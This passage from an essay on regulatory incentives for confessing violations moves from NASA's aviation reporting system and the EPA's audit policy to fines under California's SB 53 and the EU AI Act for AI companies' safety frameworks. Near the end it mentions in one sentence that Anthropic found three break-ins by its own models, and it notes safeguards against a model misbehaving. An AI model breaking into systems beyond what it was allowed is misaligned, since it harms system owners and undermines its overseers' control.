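The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report errors. Many were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA still runs this programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees the report.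 NASA then looks for hazards and warns airlines and regulators.

The protection is limited. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of an error in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. It will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, however, if the pilot

- sent NASA a report within ten days
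- made the error inadvertently
- showed no lack of competence
- had no recorded violation in the previous five years.

NASA's reporting system has received well over a million reports. We can't tell from the number of reports whether the system made flying safer, since a rise may mean that people are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them. But a regulator that relied on punishment would probably never have heard about most of these errors, because nobody was hurt and only the crew knew.

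### How large a discount?

A company that discovers its own violation faces much the same choice as the pilot. If it says nothing, it pays the fine F with probability p. If it confesses and receives a discount d, it pays (1 − d)F for certain. Confessing is cheaper when

(1 − d)F < pF, which means d > 1 − p

For confession to be worthwhile, the discount on the fine has to be over 90% if inspectors would find one violation in ten, or over 60% if they would find four in ten. Raising all fines doesn't encourage confession, because the size of the fine cancels out. More inspections encourage it, as does a heavier fine for companies that knew about a violation and hid it. The calculation leaves out reputation, which could encourage or discourage confession.

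Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it searches for violations systematically, reports them promptly and corrects them. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, so the company cannot profit by delaying disclosure.

Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that, on average, companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, which the results suggest was sensible.

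In the 2008 version of the study, however, Toffel and Short found improvement only at facilities with clean records, and it seems to have been slight. These facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and inspectors visited them less often. There was no evidence of improvement at facilities with worse records, and inspectors did not significantly relax their scrutiny there.

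A company may confess after it has already decided to clean up, so the confession may not be what caused its good behaviour. This selection effect matters less for the regulator than it did in von Stein's study of treaties, because an inspector deciding which factories to visit only needs confession to predict good behaviour.

Toffel and Short argue that admitting a violation is a fairly reliable signal because it is costly. Joining most voluntary programmes costs almost nothing, so bad companies can join as easily as good ones. The same agency described its recycling programme as "free, voluntary, flexible", and a company could take part by spending only the time it took to register online.

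### The new AI laws

Several governments now attach penalties to AI companies' safety promises.

| Law | Largest fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 for fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

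Illinois will also require audits from 2028. A legal duty would give outsiders stronger grounds for holding a company to account than the September accord, which a company can abandon without breaking any law.

California and the EU use penalties differently. California's SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover but lets the company choose its own thresholds. The EU specifies more of the framework's content. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

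The first prominent claim that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated the model's hacking ability as "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires extra protection. The Midas Project, the watchdog that checked the Seoul promises, said OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required against the model itself misbehaving.

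OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI did not think this model could. The dispute resembles the one over the Soviet radars, except that OpenAI alone had written the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

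As of December 2026, California's Attorney General does not appear to have announced a case against OpenAI, and no fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. It is too early to conclude that these penalties will go unused, as the EU's deficit fines have. The EU had been able to impose fines on model providers for only about four months, and investigators often need longer to establish what a company did.

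### What would a million dollars change?

For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days of sales. The table applies the decision rule, B + R + pF > C, to three possible fixes, using invented costs and benefits.

| Fix | Cost (C) | Benefit and reputation (B + R) | Chance of the top fine needed in California | Chance needed in the EU |
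|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a missing test report | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | 30% | 0.05% |
| Pay for thorough outside testing | $5 million | $3 million | Over 100% | 0.3% |
| Delay a major model | $100 million | $50 million | Over 100% | 8% |

A single California fine could persuade the company to publish the report, but not to do the testing or delay the release, even if the company were certain to be caught. To persuade it to delay, the state would have to prove at least 50 separate violations and win the maximum fine for each, and it is unclear whether a court would count one release as one violation or many. An EU fine could change the decision in all three cases. Even for the delay, a fine of just over $50 million, about a twelfth of the maximum, would be enough if the company were certain to receive it.

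California's fine may matter more than its size suggests because it could affect a company's reputation. A company accused by the Midas Project can say that its critics have misread its framework. A court's finding that the company had broken its own safety rules would be harder to dismiss, and business customers and investors would probably take more notice. Simmons thought regular scrutiny and a clear standard were important. An attorney general with the power to investigate could provide that scrutiny, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee a clear standard.

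The laws may also affect what companies admit. SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and hiding one can lead to a fine. But the law doesn't set a reduced fine for a company that finds and reports a breach of its own framework. In July 2026, Anthropic found three break-ins by its models by searching old records. A company worried about legal liability might prefer not to look. A fine of $1 million is probably too small to deter such a search, but admitting a breach could also help people who want to sue for much more.

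California could borrow from the aviation system and waive the fine for companies that report an inadvertent breach within a few days and correct it. Someone would then have to decide which breaches were inadvertent, which is easier when a pilot has misheard an altitude than when a company has chosen to release a model.

### Are companies promising less?

A company can avoid a fine for breaking a promise by keeping it or by wording it so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so it can legally relax a threshold before releasing a model that would have crossed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It concludes that the frameworks are more useful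 to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

The timing doesn't suggest that California's penalties caused most of these changes. Google, Meta and OpenAI attached conditions to their promises in early 2025, and xAI weakened its framework that August, before the governor signed SB 53 at the end of September. Lawmakers had been debating such rules since 2024, so company lawyers may have anticipated the penalties, but competition explains the changes at least as well.

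Anthropic's case fits the suspicion better, because it dropped its pause promise in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. But Anthropic blamed competition and weak regulation, and the fine itself can hardly have been decisive. If Anthropic had thought there was a 20% chance of breaking the promise and a 50% chance of paying the full $1 million if it did, the expected fine would have been $100,000, while pausing a major model could cost a thousand times as much.

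Legal deadlines may also have had the opposite effect, by encouraging the fuller frameworks that some companies published in 2026. The laws may therefore have led companies to write about more subjects while promising less on the most expensive one. That would be a reasonable response to a law that requires a framework to cover certain subjects but lets the company decide how strict to be on each.

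SB 53 allows a rough test because its duty to publish and follow a framework applies only to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Researchers could count how often companies above and below that threshold changed "will" to "may" before and after January 2026. Both groups are small, and they differ in many other ways. But if only the larger companies had softened their wording after the law took effect, fear of the penalty would become a more convincing explanation.
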